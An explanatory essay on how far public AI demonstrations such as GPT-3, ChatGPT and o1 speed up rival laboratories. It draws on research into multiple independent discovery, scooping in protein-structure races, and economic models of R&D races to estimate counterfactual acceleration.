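# How much do AI demonstrations speed up rivals, and how much would rivals have discovered anyway?

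## What it means to say that a release sped rivals up

When one AI company shows a system that does something new, a competitor tends to show a similar one within months, sometimes within weeks. An outsider can't tell from the dates alone how much the first demonstration sped up the second. Suppose a rival follows after three months. It may have started from nothing on the day of the announcement, and without the news it might have needed two more years. Or it may already have been three months from finishing, in which case the news saved it no time.

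Three products of the American company OpenAI are the usual examples. GPT-3 (2020) was a language model, a program that learns to predict text. It was much larger than earlier language models and could take on a new task from a few written examples. ChatGPT (November 2022) gave the general public access to a descendant of GPT-3 through a free chat page. o1 (September 2024) was the first prominent "reasoning model", which works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers.

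### The lag and the time saved

The *observed lag* is the time from the demonstration to the rival's matching result. The *counterfactual date* is when the rival would have reached that result without the demonstration. The *acceleration* is the time the demonstration saved the rival, which is the counterfactual date minus the actual date of the rival's result. The lag follows from two known dates, but the acceleration has to be estimated because no one can observe the counterfactual date.

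Take o1. The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), came out on 12 September 2024. On 20 November DeepSeek (2024), a Chinese laboratory, put out a model called DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and claimed that it performed at the level of o1-preview, the early version of o1 that OpenAI had opened to users, on two sets of mathematics problems named AIME and MATH. The observed lag is 69 days. If DeepSeek would have got there on 20 December without o1, the acceleration is 30 days. If it would have needed until November 2025, the acceleration is a year. And if DeepSeek was going to finish on 20 November whatever OpenAI did, the acceleration is zero. The 69 days fit all three stories. They don't even put a ceiling on the answer, since a rival can follow quickly and still have saved years. (The figure could also be negative, if news of someone else's success drew a laboratory off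 a good path and onto a worse one.)

The lag also depends on what counts as a match. By OpenAI's figures, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the AIME problems on the first try and the full o1 solved 74.4%, so DeepSeek was claiming to match the weaker of the two. In the forum thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, one user who tried the new model found it level with o1-preview at high-school competition mathematics but noticeably worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. This was one person's informal test, but it shows that 69 days is the lag for a particular skill, and that a broader standard would give a longer one.

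### What rivals learn, and what they copy

The *demonstration effect* is the change in a rival's work that happens because its people learn that someone has achieved something, or that customers want it. It excludes copying code, outputs or weights (the numbers a model acquires in training).

A rival can learn from a release, first of all, that the thing is feasible. Before anyone has done it, a research director weighing an expensive project has to allow for the chance that it fails outright. Afterwards most of that worry is gone. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether laboratories with less computing power can keep up, calls this a "four minute mile" effect, in which others see that they can do it too and put effort into reproducing it. One of the essay's examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its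 release, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. Besides knowing that AlphaFold 2 worked, the team knew the outline of its design, though not the exact architecture or the training methods. The seven months are again only a lag, so they don't show when the team would have built such a system without AlphaFold 2 to imitate.

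News of demand is a different kind of information, and ChatGPT is a good example. OpenAI (2022) said in the launch post that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as its earlier model InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in data collection. A competitor's engineer would have found few technical secrets in the post, but the competitor could later learn from the public's response that very many people wanted to talk to such a program.

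A release can also give rivals direction, by showing which of many possible projects deserves the money. The research organisation Rethink Priorities concluded from its case studies that DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3. They seemed to be held up because they had not grasped how useful such models were, or how predictably the benefits grew with size. The o1 announcement also gave rivals direction. OpenAI named its general method, large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and published plots in which the model's accuracy on AIME rose both with more training and with more time to think. A laboratory that read those plots knew which approach to pursue, even though OpenAI did not publish the details of how to carry it out.

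OpenAI also withheld o1's raw chains of thought, showing users a summary instead, and listed "competitive advantage" among its reasons. Rivals can train their own models on text that a leading model produces, which the industry loosely calls distillation. This can shorten a lag considerably. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy but weakly guesses that a laboratory might need several times less computing power this way. Leaks, published methods and researchers who change employer also shorten lags, but neither these nor distillation are effects of a demonstration.

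The dispute over DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how hard it is to tell from outside what helped a rival. David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, but Fortune (2025) noted that he gave no details. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports a different explanation from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work. Both explanations can be partly true, but they imply different counterfactuals. If DeepSeek relied on OpenAI's outputs, an announcement without public access would have helped it much less. If it relied on published papers, it would have had them even without OpenAI's demonstration. A public release shows rivals what is possible and also gives them outputs to use, so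 its total effect can be larger than its demonstration effect.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines how long it takes various groups to get a usable substitute for a dangerous model that its developer withholds. The paper lists independent development, theft, leakage, distillation, access through intermediaries and competitors' releases as possible routes, and dates each group's access by whichever route comes through first. Withholding therefore delays only the groups that lack another route. The same reasoning applies to news. Without the demonstration, a rival would depend on its next-quickest route, which might take anywhere from a week to years longer.

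### Silence, or no leader at all

"Had the demonstration not happened" can mean that the leader builds the system but does not show it (the *no-announcement case*) or that the leader never builds it (the *no-leader case*). People arguing about AI releases switch between the two without saying so, and the two cases can give very different answers about how much a release sped rivals up.

In a hypothetical case, a leader shows a system in January and a rival matches it in April. If the leader had kept quiet, word would still have spread through gossip and staff changing jobs, and the rival would have had its own version in December. If the leader had never built the system, nothing could have leaked, and the rival would have had its version the following June, after a third laboratory showed something similar. The release therefore sped the rival up by eight months compared with the leader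 keeping quiet, and by fourteen months compared with the leader never building the system.

The no-leader case will often give a larger estimate of the speedup than the no-announcement case, because it removes both the announcement and everything else the leader's project put into circulation. But the estimate could be smaller if the leader's engineers, chips and money would have gone to the rival, which might then have finished sooner than if the leader had worked in silence. The no-announcement case also depends on how long the silence lasts. Holding a result back for six months is different from never publishing it, and in either case a third laboratory may make the same demonstration and end the secret.

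Measuring the effect of an announcement requires the no-announcement case, while measuring the effect of a company's whole project on the field requires the no-leader case. If an estimate doesn't specify which case it uses, it is hard for readers to check and they can easily misquote it.

### Capability, product, milestone

People also have different dates in mind when they say a release sped rivals up. They may mean the date when a rival first has a working model internally, the date when it releases a product, or the date of a distant milestone such as general AI, a system that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. A demonstration may bring one of these dates forward without changing the others.

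Even the leader can have a capability for months before releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but built it on a model from a series that had finished training early that year. Outsiders mostly have to guess how long this gap is for rivals. Epoch AI repeats a rumour, which it labels as word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic did not release one until February 2025. If the rumour is right, Anthropic was about two weeks behind in capability but five months behind in products, so a study that used release dates would overstate the capability lag. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so counting from the announcement leaves out part of OpenAI's head start.

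Release dates can change without any change in capability. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and a few days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) mentions a theory among commentators that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but adds that no public evidence confirms it. If the theory is true, Kimi K3 may have led Anthropic to release Opus 5 earlier without affecting when Anthropic finished developing it.

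Saving rivals months on one step brings a distant milestone such as general AI closer only if that step was holding up progress toward it. Epoch AI argues that computing power matters more than anything else in deciding who can compete at the front. A laboratory that learns a technique a year early but can't get the chips may reach the later goal at about the same time as it would have anyway. General AI also arrives when the first developer builds it, so saving a trailing laboratory a year changes that date only if the laboratory takes the lead, its work helps whoever is ahead, or its pursuit makes the leader hurry. Otherwise, the saving mostly changes who is close behind. Evidence that o1 saved rivals six months would therefore be only weak evidence that it brought general AI six months closer.

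### Shared causes and two opposite mistakes

Laboratories also move together because of *shared causes* unrelated to one another's announcements, such as cheaper computing or a paper they have all read. When the price of a large training run falls far enough, several companies can afford one in the same season, and their results come out close together. The outcome may be a *parallel independent discovery*, or *multiple*, in which two or more groups reach much the same result without learning it from each other. Multiples have a long history in science, so closeness in time is poor evidence of influence. In his calculation, Commey assumes that each group's date is independent of the others' and rules out common shocks. This keeps the mathematics tractable, but the assumption does not hold for real laboratories, which buy similar chips and read the same papers.

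Funding is hard to classify without evidence about why investors invested. If they would have funded AI anyway, the funding is a shared cause and remains in the scenario without the demonstration. If they invested because they had seen ChatGPT, the funding counts as part of the acceleration ChatGPT caused.

It is a common mistake to credit a demonstration with everything that came after it. In February 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and social media users called it a cut-price version of the American model. Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* noted that there was no suggestion of borrowing. The timing alone makes a large effect implausible. If GLM-5 took three months to train, which Epoch AI considers a plausible length for a new training run, Z.ai started well before Opus 4.6 came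 out. The announcement could have changed little about GLM-5 except its release date. GLM-5 still wasn't necessarily an independent discovery, because Z.ai may have learned a great deal from earlier models, including Anthropic's. The effect of those earlier demonstrations has to be estimated separately, even if the estimate for Opus 4.6 is zero.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that the demonstration changed nothing because a rival already had a project under way. A project can exist for years with two people and a small share of the company's computers. When the rival would have succeeded without the demonstration depends on how fast the project was moving and whether anyone with a budget believed in it. According to Rethink Priorities, Google and DeepMind before GPT-3 had nearly everything they needed to build a model like it except the conviction that it was worth building, so a list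 of their assets at the time would have made them look closer than they were.

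## How often discoveries are made independently

How often separate groups make the same discovery in other fields is one guide to whether a rival would have made an AI discovery anyway. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of inventions made independently by more than one person. The list had 148 entries, according to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The best-known examples are the development of calculus by Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, and the theory of evolution by natural selection, by Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at nearly the same time.

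The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that such cases suggest discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have built up and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He had already assembled 264 cases in a 1961 paper, according to lecture slides by the economist Carolyn Stein. A passage from that paper, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes, makes the stronger claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery made by only one person is an exception that needs explaining.

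One of Merton's examples was Henry Cavendish. Many of his discoveries remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again without having heard of his results. This is about the closest historical example of the no-announcement case, but it doesn't show how much sooner they would have made the discoveries if he had published.

A list of examples can't give a rate. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, that the compilers never surveyed ideas in general, so nobody knows how many ideas to divide the 148 by. Famous discoveries are also the easiest for a compiler to find, because their priority disputes are the best documented.

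Frequent multiples also don't show that discoveries are inevitable, because chance alone can produce them. Suppose that many groups each have a small, independent chance of making a given discovery, and that on average one group per discovery succeeds. Under the Poisson distribution, two or more groups would make 26% of the possible discoveries, exactly one group would make 37%, and nobody would make the remaining 37%. A historian could then find many multiples but no record of the discoveries that everyone had missed.

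### Attempts at a rate

The simplest approach is to ask scientists. In the spring of 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists, and asked whether anyone had ever "anticipated" (scooped) them. Clancy reports that 63% said this had happened at least once and 16% said it had happened more than once. These figures cover whole careers. The more useful figure for a single project is the 1.2% who said someone had already anticipated their current work. Clancy assumes that people were on average halfway through a project and doubles this to about 2.5% per project.

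The career figure and the project figure are more consistent than they seem, because a scientist who takes on 40 projects, each with a 2.5% risk of being beaten to the result, has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once. But Hagstrom's respondents decided for themselves what counted as the same result, and those who never saw the rival paper couldn't report being beaten.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein (2025), used much better records. They came from the Protein Data Bank, an archive to which structural biologists upload the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require the upload before publication, and the archive keeps it confidential until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months after the upload. A second team that uploads the same structure while the first team's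 is still hidden almost certainly worked independently.

In one such race, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded the structure of a protein complex to an archive on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded a nearly identical one on 3 April. The archive released the Irvine structure on 19 June. The Leiden team learned of it while its own paper was under review.

Hill and Stein examined 67,297 structures from 1999 to 2017 and found that 3,279, or 5%, were in a race of this kind. They put a team's chance of being scooped between upload and release at 2.9%. (Clancy reports this as a share of proteins, but in the published paper it is the chance for each uploaded structure.) This is probably the cleanest measurement available, because a protein's structure is a well-defined question with one right answer and the archive holds nearly every completed structure. It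 still leaves out teams that were beaten before they finished, and the count of races excludes near-ties, such as pairs of papers that a journal publishes side by side. But the count also includes some races between teams working on closely related proteins, because Hill and Stein treat two proteins as the same if their sequences are at least 50% similar.

They also asked structural biologists to guess the chance that someone would scoop a promising, finished project before publication. The average guess was 27%, but the measured figure was only 8.1%, even in a comparable subsample built around papers in *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. Scientists may have counted looser kinds of overlap, which would explain some of the gap. Still, the gap is a reason for caution when people in an industry say that their competitors were about to do the same thing.

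Other fields lack an archive like this, so researchers have to infer from the text or citations whether two papers report the same discovery. In a study that Clancy describes, Painter and colleagues (2020) looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011. They found 3,488 that appeared again in at least one later year. In 197 cases (5.6%), more than one paper introduced the word in the same year. This overcounts independent discoveries, since one author using a new word in two papers would be counted, and Clancy guesses that the true figure is nearer 2 to 3%. The method also misses people who gave the same idea different names, or who published it a few weeks apart but in different calendar years.

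Michaël Bikard (2020) looked instead for pairs of papers that other authors habitually cite together inside the same brackets, on the theory that such pairs report the same finding. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, which is equal to less than 0.04% of its 29.3 million papers. But a paper could be counted only if it had at least five citations and if at least three papers citing both papers in the pair were available in full text. Clancy doesn't know how many papers qualify. If one in ten does, the rate is about 0.4%. If one in a hundred does, it is 3.7%, which is in the range of the other academic studies. The method also misses cases where one paper got nearly all the credit.

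Patents give the lowest figure. Until 2013 the United States awarded patents to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office decided between them in a proceeding called an interference. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) gathered all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from 1996 to 2012, since decisions take a few years, and gets a rate of 0.02%. He counts every decision as a case of independent invention, including settlements and the few cases in which the office ruled that there had been no interference, which makes the figure too high. But the figure also omits inventors who found their invention in the records and never applied, which makes it too low.

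Another estimate from patent records is far higher. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million American patents and found that examiners had used about 14% of them to reject a later application as not new. Many of these rejections affect only part of an application, so Clancy scales the figure down to at most 8% over a decade. Some later applicants may also have adapted an invention they had read about, which would not be independent discovery. Still, 8% is 400 times the 0.02% estimate, which also comes from the American patent system. Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they count as the same discovery and how long they allow for a second inventor to appear.

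### From a rate to a waiting time

All but the last of these figures describe near-simultaneous discovery. Estimating an acceleration requires knowing how long someone else would have taken to make the discovery if the first group had dropped the project. Clancy uses a simple calculation to estimate this delay from the rate of near-simultaneous discovery. Suppose that a project takes a year and that the chance of someone else publishing the result in that year is *p*. If the first group gives up and the chance stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has published after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

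If *p* is 2% a year, the probability that the idea is still undiscovered after 20 years is 67%. If *p* is 3%, it is 54%, and if *p* is 10%, it is 12%. So a typical idea, once dropped, has a slightly better than even chance of staying undiscovered for two decades. The same formula gives the time at which the chance of rediscovery reaches one half.

| Chance of rediscovery per year | Chance that nobody finds it in 20 years | Time until even odds of rediscovery |
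|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | about 690 years |
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 6.6 years |
| 75% | almost nil | 6 months |

The result depends heavily on the period the 2 to 3% covers. Clancy notes that if it covers a two-year project, the chance that the idea stays missing for 20 years rises to between 74 and 82%. But Hill and Stein's 2.9% for proteins covers only the few months between upload and release. If that gap averages four months, the yearly risk is about 8%, and the chance that nobody else solves the structure in 20 years is only about 17%. The best data therefore suggest that rediscovery is quicker than Clancy's headline range implies, at least for proteins.

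The assumption that the chance of finding an idea stays constant may also be wrong. As Clancy says, a missed idea could become easier to find as related knowledge grows, or harder as the field moves on.

An average rate of rediscovery can also badly mislead anyone who wants to know about a particular discovery. Suppose that the most popular tenth of ideas have a 20% chance of rediscovery each year and the rest have about 1.1%. The average is still 3%, as in the table, but 72% of ideas would go 20 years without being rediscovered, compared with 54% if every idea had the average chance. Among the popular tenth, only about 1% would go that long. This matters for AI releases because people nearly always ask about conspicuous ones.

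### Problems that look important draw more groups

There is good evidence that important problems attract more competition. In Hill and Stein's data, papers on protein structures that teams raced to solve received about 26 citations over five years, compared with about 17 for papers on other structures. This difference alone doesn't show that importance drew the competition, since a protein might attract attention because two teams had raced for it.

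Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, predicted each structure's citations from facts a scientist could have known before starting, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and what organism it came from. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th percentile, an increase of 60%. Interest is far more lopsided at the very top, where, according to Clancy, the most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Many such submissions, however, are follow-up work and not attempts to be first.

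Other fields show the same tendency. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to say that someone else had reported their findings first, even after controlling for how many papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that patent examiners were more likely to use a valuable patent than a minor one as grounds for rejecting a later application.

Clancy concludes that science has plenty of redundancy for its central ideas and little for its minor ones. His 10% annual chance that someone else would discover an important idea is an illustrative guess. Raising a 3% annual chance by 60% would bring it only to about 5%, which leaves a 36% chance that the idea would still be undiscovered after 20 years. The 8.1% that Hill and Stein found around papers in the top journals gives more support to a high figure, particularly since it covers months rather than a year.

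More groups pursue a discovery when people can see in advance that it is important. Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance became clear only afterwards, because few people were trying to make them and one group giving up could delay them for a long time. If Rethink Priorities is right that Google and DeepMind had not grasped how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, then before 2020 such a model was closer to the fragile kind, even though the companies that could have built one were among the richest in the world. Once a demonstration has made the importance plain, other groups start working on the problem, and it becomes easy to forget how few were working on it before.

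### Discoveries that never appear

All of these counts depend on the second group leaving some trace, which it often won't. A *forestalled discovery* is an independent discovery that never appears because the group heard of the first one and stopped or changed course. Academics have good reason to stop, since most of the credit goes to whoever publishes first, and an inventor can't patent what someone else has already patented.

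If second groups would have made 40 of 100 discoveries within two years, but 30 of those groups hear the news and turn to something else, a researcher who later counts discoveries made more than once ("multiples") will find only 10. The count greatly understates how replaceable the first discoverers were. This bias grows as news travels faster, so a field with very open communication could show few multiples even if nearly every discovery had several groups close behind.

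Hill and Stein could observe part of this because structural biologists usually record when they collected their X-ray data, typically a year or two before they upload a finished structure. The economists used these dates to identify 1,778 cases in which a team had its data but a competitor published before it could finish. They found only 979 comparable cases in which the competitor published after the upload. Counting only finished work therefore misses most of the competition visible in the archive, and even the 1,778 cases leave out teams that gave up and never uploaded anything.

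Teams that carried on after a competitor published took about 1.4 years longer from data collection to release than teams that had uploaded before their competitor published. They were more likely to put several proteins into one paper, and their titles mentioned "structure" less often and words such as "function" or "mechanism" more often. They also made more use of a technique that solves a new structure by using a similar existing one as a template, and the winner's structure could serve as that template. The competitor's publication therefore gave these teams both technical help and a reason to aim at something broader. The long gap between the two papers is a poor measure of how far behind the second team had been, because the first team's success lengthened it.

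A count of multiples can also be too high, because the second group may have heard something about the first group's work through a conference or a colleague. The confidential archive makes this unlikely for proteins. It is a bigger concern for the lists of famous examples, where historians have to rely on participants' accounts of who knew what.

### A few laboratories with the same goal

The rates in these studies can't be applied directly to AI companies, because they are averages over thousands of topics, most of which hardly anyone was working on. To have even odds of matching a result within six months of the leader, a rival needs a 75% yearly chance of success. That is far above anything in the academic data, including Clancy's 10%, but it is plausible when several companies with billions of dollars have already put large teams on the same visible problem. A rival that matches a release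 within six months therefore does not necessarily owe nearly all of its speed to the demonstration.

Whether a company would have made a discovery anyway depends more on how far it had already committed itself to the work than on its wealth. The teams in the protein races had chosen the same target and finished the work, so the races are the best academic parallel to laboratories that were already training similar systems, but a poor one to a laboratory that could have started such a project and had not.

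Scientists and AI companies also respond differently to being beaten to a result. A scientist may abandon the work, so counts of matching papers tend to understate independent discovery. An AI company usually has good reason to continue, because customers will buy a second chatbot, whereas a journal may not publish a second paper on the same protein. Many matching AI systems therefore appear, but many of them come from companies that had seen the leader's system and adjusted their plans, so counting them is likely to exaggerate independent discovery. The count also depends on how strict the match has to be, and two chatbots are much harder to compare than two protein structures.

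The studies also address whether *anyone* else would have made the discovery, whereas people who ask about acceleration often have a particular rival in mind. Suppose that five laboratories each have an independent 30% chance of reaching a result within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83%, even though each laboratory will more likely than not fail. In practice, shared causes make the laboratories' chances rise and fall together, so 83% will usually be too high, but the chance for a single laboratory is still 30%. Estimating that chance requires evidence about the laboratory's own projects, staff and budget before the announcement, not a general rate of multiple discoveries.

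## A model of how news of success changes a rival's date

The evidence on multiples gives a rough chance that someone else would have made a discovery. To turn that chance into months saved, we need a model of how long a rival takes and how the news changes that time. The simplest version gives the rival one pace before the news and another afterwards. Every rate, team size and probability in the worked examples is invented to show the arithmetic.

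### A constant chance of success

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a group makes the discovery, given that it hasn't already. At a rate of 0.5 a year, the group has about a 1 in 730 chance of success on any given day. Its chance over a whole year is 39% rather than 50%, because it can make the discovery only once. If the rate stays constant, the average wait is one divided by the rate, or two years in this case.

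Suppose a rival has a rate of *a* before the leader's announcement and *b* after it. From the day of the announcement, the rival would wait 1/*a* on average without the news and 1/*b* with it. The difference is what the news saves:

expected acceleration = 1/*a* − 1/*b*

| Rival's effort before the news | Rate before (*a*) | Rate after (*b*) | Average wait without the news | Average wait with the news | Expected acceleration |
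|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 a year | 2 a year | 24 months | 6 months | 18 months |
| Strong | 1.5 a year | 2 a year | 8 months | 6 months | 2 months |

Both rivals match the leader after six months on average, but the news saved one of them 18 months and the other only two. The lag depends only on *b*, so estimating the time saved also requires evidence of *a*, the rival's pace before it heard the news.

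Even *b* is hard to estimate from a single lag. At a rate of 2 a year, one rival in ten would match the leader within 19 days, and another one in ten would take more than 13 months. If we know only that one rival took exactly six months, the usual 95% confidence interval for its average wait runs from under two months to nearly 20 years.

### Work that remains

With a constant hazard rate, a group that has worked for three years is no closer to success than one that began yesterday. This property, called memorylessness, is reasonable for a search that could turn up the answer on any day, but not for building a large AI model, where a team that has already collected its data and written its training code has less left to do. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, modeled a research race in which past work does count and found that under some conditions the firm that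 is behind tries to catch up.

One of his examples is the Human Genome Project, the public effort to read human DNA, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after a challenge from the private company Celera. The two years between the planned dates would equal the acceleration only if the project would otherwise have finished in 2005 and met the new date because of Celera.

When a project consists of known steps, it is easier to count the work that remains. The news can save time by making the project start sooner and by bringing in more people and computing power:

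acceleration = delay before the project would have started + time saved by the extra staff and computing

Suppose 60 person-months of work remain and the news leads the company to enlarge its team from 10 people to 30. The larger team finishes in two months, so the observed lag is two months whether or not the project was already running. If it was already running, the original team would have finished in six months, so the acceleration is four months. If the company would not otherwise have started for another year, a team of 10 would have finished 18 months after the announcement, so the acceleration is 16 months.

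Four months is also the most the extra 20 people could save, because that figure assumes they are useful from their first day and the work divides neatly among them. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* assumes that a firm's hazard rate rises only with the square root of its spending. If the same rule applied to team size, tripling the team would make the work go about 1.7 times as fast. The project would then take three and a half months, and the extra staff would save two and a half.

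Firms pay to develop innovations faster. Sarıkaya (2011), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Information Asymmetry*, cites a study by the economist Edwin Mansfield of 60 Japanese and American firms and their innovations from 1975 to 1985. According to Sarıkaya, the Japanese firms devoted twice the resources to shortening development because they believed delay would cost them more of the profit.

Some steps can't be sped up by spending more. Klein, Marlats and Menager (2026) study races in which results arrive only some time after the investment, a lag they say economists have largely overlooked. They mention the New Horizons probe, which left Earth in 2006 and passed Pluto in 2015. News of a rival's success in 2010 could not have made the probe reach Pluto sooner.

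A training run has a similar effect on a smaller scale. Suppose three of the project's six months are a run that the company can't shorten with the chips it has. Tripling the staff then shortens only the other three months, to one, so the project takes four months instead of six. A fixed step like this also helps to date the start of a project, as the GLM-5 example showed.

### Doubt about whether it can be done

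The model so far applies to a rival that knows the project will eventually work. Often a rival doesn't know this, and news of success may determine whether it continues the project at all.

Suppose a group gives an approach a 50% chance of working. If the approach does work, the group's hazard rate is 0.5 a year. It tries for two years and fails. If the approach can't work, failure was certain. If it can, the chance of failing for two years is e^(−0.5 × 2), or about 37%. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how probable it made the evidence:

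chance that it works, after two years of failure = (0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.27

The group's confidence has fallen from 50% to 27% when a rival succeeds with the same approach. The success shows that the approach can work, so the group's confidence rises to 100%.

In practice, an announcement leaves the group a little short of certain that the approach works, because announcements can be wrong. Suppose a rival had a 60% chance of announcing success if the approach worked, and a 2% chance of announcing it mistakenly if the approach didn't. The announcement would then raise the group's confidence from 27% to 92%.

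Hussain's example of a mistaken announcement is cold fusion. In 1989 Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, two scientists at the University of Utah, announced that they had produced energy by nuclear fusion at room temperature. Many laboratories rushed to repeat the experiment, and most failed. This is an unusually pure example of a demonstration effect, although it accelerated nothing useful, because the laboratories had no working device to copy and changed their plans on the claim alone.

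News of this kind saves a rival time only by changing decisions that depend on confidence, such as how many people to assign and whether to quit. It does not make the problem easier, so a group that would have kept working at the same pace whatever it believed saves no time. In Hussain's model, a firm's best research effort is the effort it would make if it were sure of success, multiplied by its confidence, so a firm that is 27% confident works at 27% of full pace.

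We can put this rule into the formula for constant rates. In the no-announcement case the approach does work, because the leader has used it, but the rival doesn't know that. If its confidence is *p* and its rate at full effort is *h*, its actual rate without the news is *ph*. The news raises the rate to *h*, so that

expected acceleration = (1/*h*) × (1/*p* − 1)

With *h* at 0.5 a year, the group with 27% confidence saves about 5.4 years, while a group with 90% confidence saves less than three months. Doubtful groups gain the most because doubt had reduced their effort the most. Under this rule, 5.4 years is an underestimate, since further failures would have made the doubtful group cut its effort again.

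A company might also stop a project once its confidence falls too low. If the threshold were 30%, the group in the example would have quit after about 20 months. It would not have succeeded on its own, and without the leader's announcement it would have waited for another group's. The average acceleration across many rivals can therefore depend heavily on a few that had quit or never started.

### Learning from a rival's success

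*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) analyses how a firm should react when a rival gets ahead in a race that may be impossible to finish. In *Startups and Upstarts*, Awaya and Krishna (2019) credit Choi with the first study of races in which firms don't know their own hazard rates.

In Choi's model, as Sarıkaya describes it, two firms race to complete two stages, and the first to finish both takes the entire prize. Each pays a constant running cost and can see the other's progress. They know the hazard rate for the second stage, but the rate for the first stage has some probability of being zero, in which case neither firm can ever complete it.

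When one firm completes the first stage, the follower becomes less likely to win, which is a reason to leave the race. But the follower also learns that the stage is possible, which can shorten the time it expects to need. Choi sums up the follower's reasoning as "If you can do that, why not me?" Either effect can be larger. If the firms had known the hazard rate from the start, the rival's success would have been purely bad news. Choi suggests that the model may also explain why firms sometimes shelve innovations, presumably because showing one would encourage a competitor.

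Sarıkaya reports that firms in Choi's model spend at a fixed rate and can't choose to work harder. If so, Hussain slightly overstates the result in saying that the follower speeds up, because the follower only stays in the race longer than it otherwise would. Staying can still bring its finish date forward a great deal, since a firm that leaves never finishes.

Choi's own example was superconductivity, the ability of some materials to carry electricity without resistance when very cold. In 1986 two IBM scientists found a material that did this at about −238°C. That was still too cold for most practical uses, but it was warmer than earlier superconductors needed, and the discovery encouraged other scientists to look for materials that worked at even higher temperatures.

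The argument relies on firms seeing each other's successes. In *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, Song and Zhao (2016) let a firm hide that it has completed the first stage. They prove that the model has only one symmetric equilibrium, in which both firms follow the same plan and neither would gain by departing from it. Under this plan, a firm that succeeds early announces it and collects the credit, while one that succeeds later keeps quiet because its discouraged opponent may be about to quit. A firm that goes long enough without success gives up. Leaders are therefore most likely to stay silent when their rivals have become doubtful, which is when an announcement would save those rivals the most time.

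Song and Zhao also assume that the first stage is either possible for both firms or impossible for both. Awaya and Krishna point out that if each firm's chances were independent of the other's, neither could learn from the other's results. Real laboratories' chances are partly linked. If the leader succeeded with ten times as many chips as a rival can afford, the rival learns that the approach works at that scale, but not that it would work with fewer chips.

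Rivals learn from news of failure in the same way. Awaya and Krishna describe a new type of television screen that looked promising around 2006. The main competitors were Sony and a joint venture of Canon and Toshiba. Sony publicly abandoned the technology in 2009, and other firms soon did the same.

Learning from others also affects how hard groups work before there is any news. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) models this effect. (In economics, a bandit is a choice whose payoff people can discover only by trying it.) Each player divides its effort between a safe activity with a known return and a risky one that is either good or worthless for everybody. If the risky activity is good, it pays out at random times, more often for players who put more effort into it. Players see one another's efforts and results, so they share the same confidence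 *p* that the risky activity is good. While nobody succeeds, *p* falls at the rate *K*λ*p*(1 − *p*), where *K* is the players' combined effort on the risky activity and λ is the hazard rate of success for one player who puts all its effort into it, if it is good. The first success raises *p* to 1.

Keller and colleagues prove that the players experiment too little in every equilibrium in which their choices depend only on that shared confidence, because each would rather learn from the others' experiments than run its own. In the one symmetric equilibrium, they all stop at the same level of confidence as a player working alone, so adding players doesn't increase the total amount of experimentation.

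An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect is. Suppose λ is 0.5 a year, the players start with 50% confidence and discount future returns at 10% a year, and the risky activity, if it is good, is worth twice the safe one. By the paper's formulas, a lone player would work on the risky activity for 3.6 years before giving up, when its confidence had fallen to 14%. Three players acting separately would also do 3.6 years of work in total, or 1.2 years each. If they cooperated fully, they would do 5.5 years of work in total and stop when their confidence had fallen to 6%.

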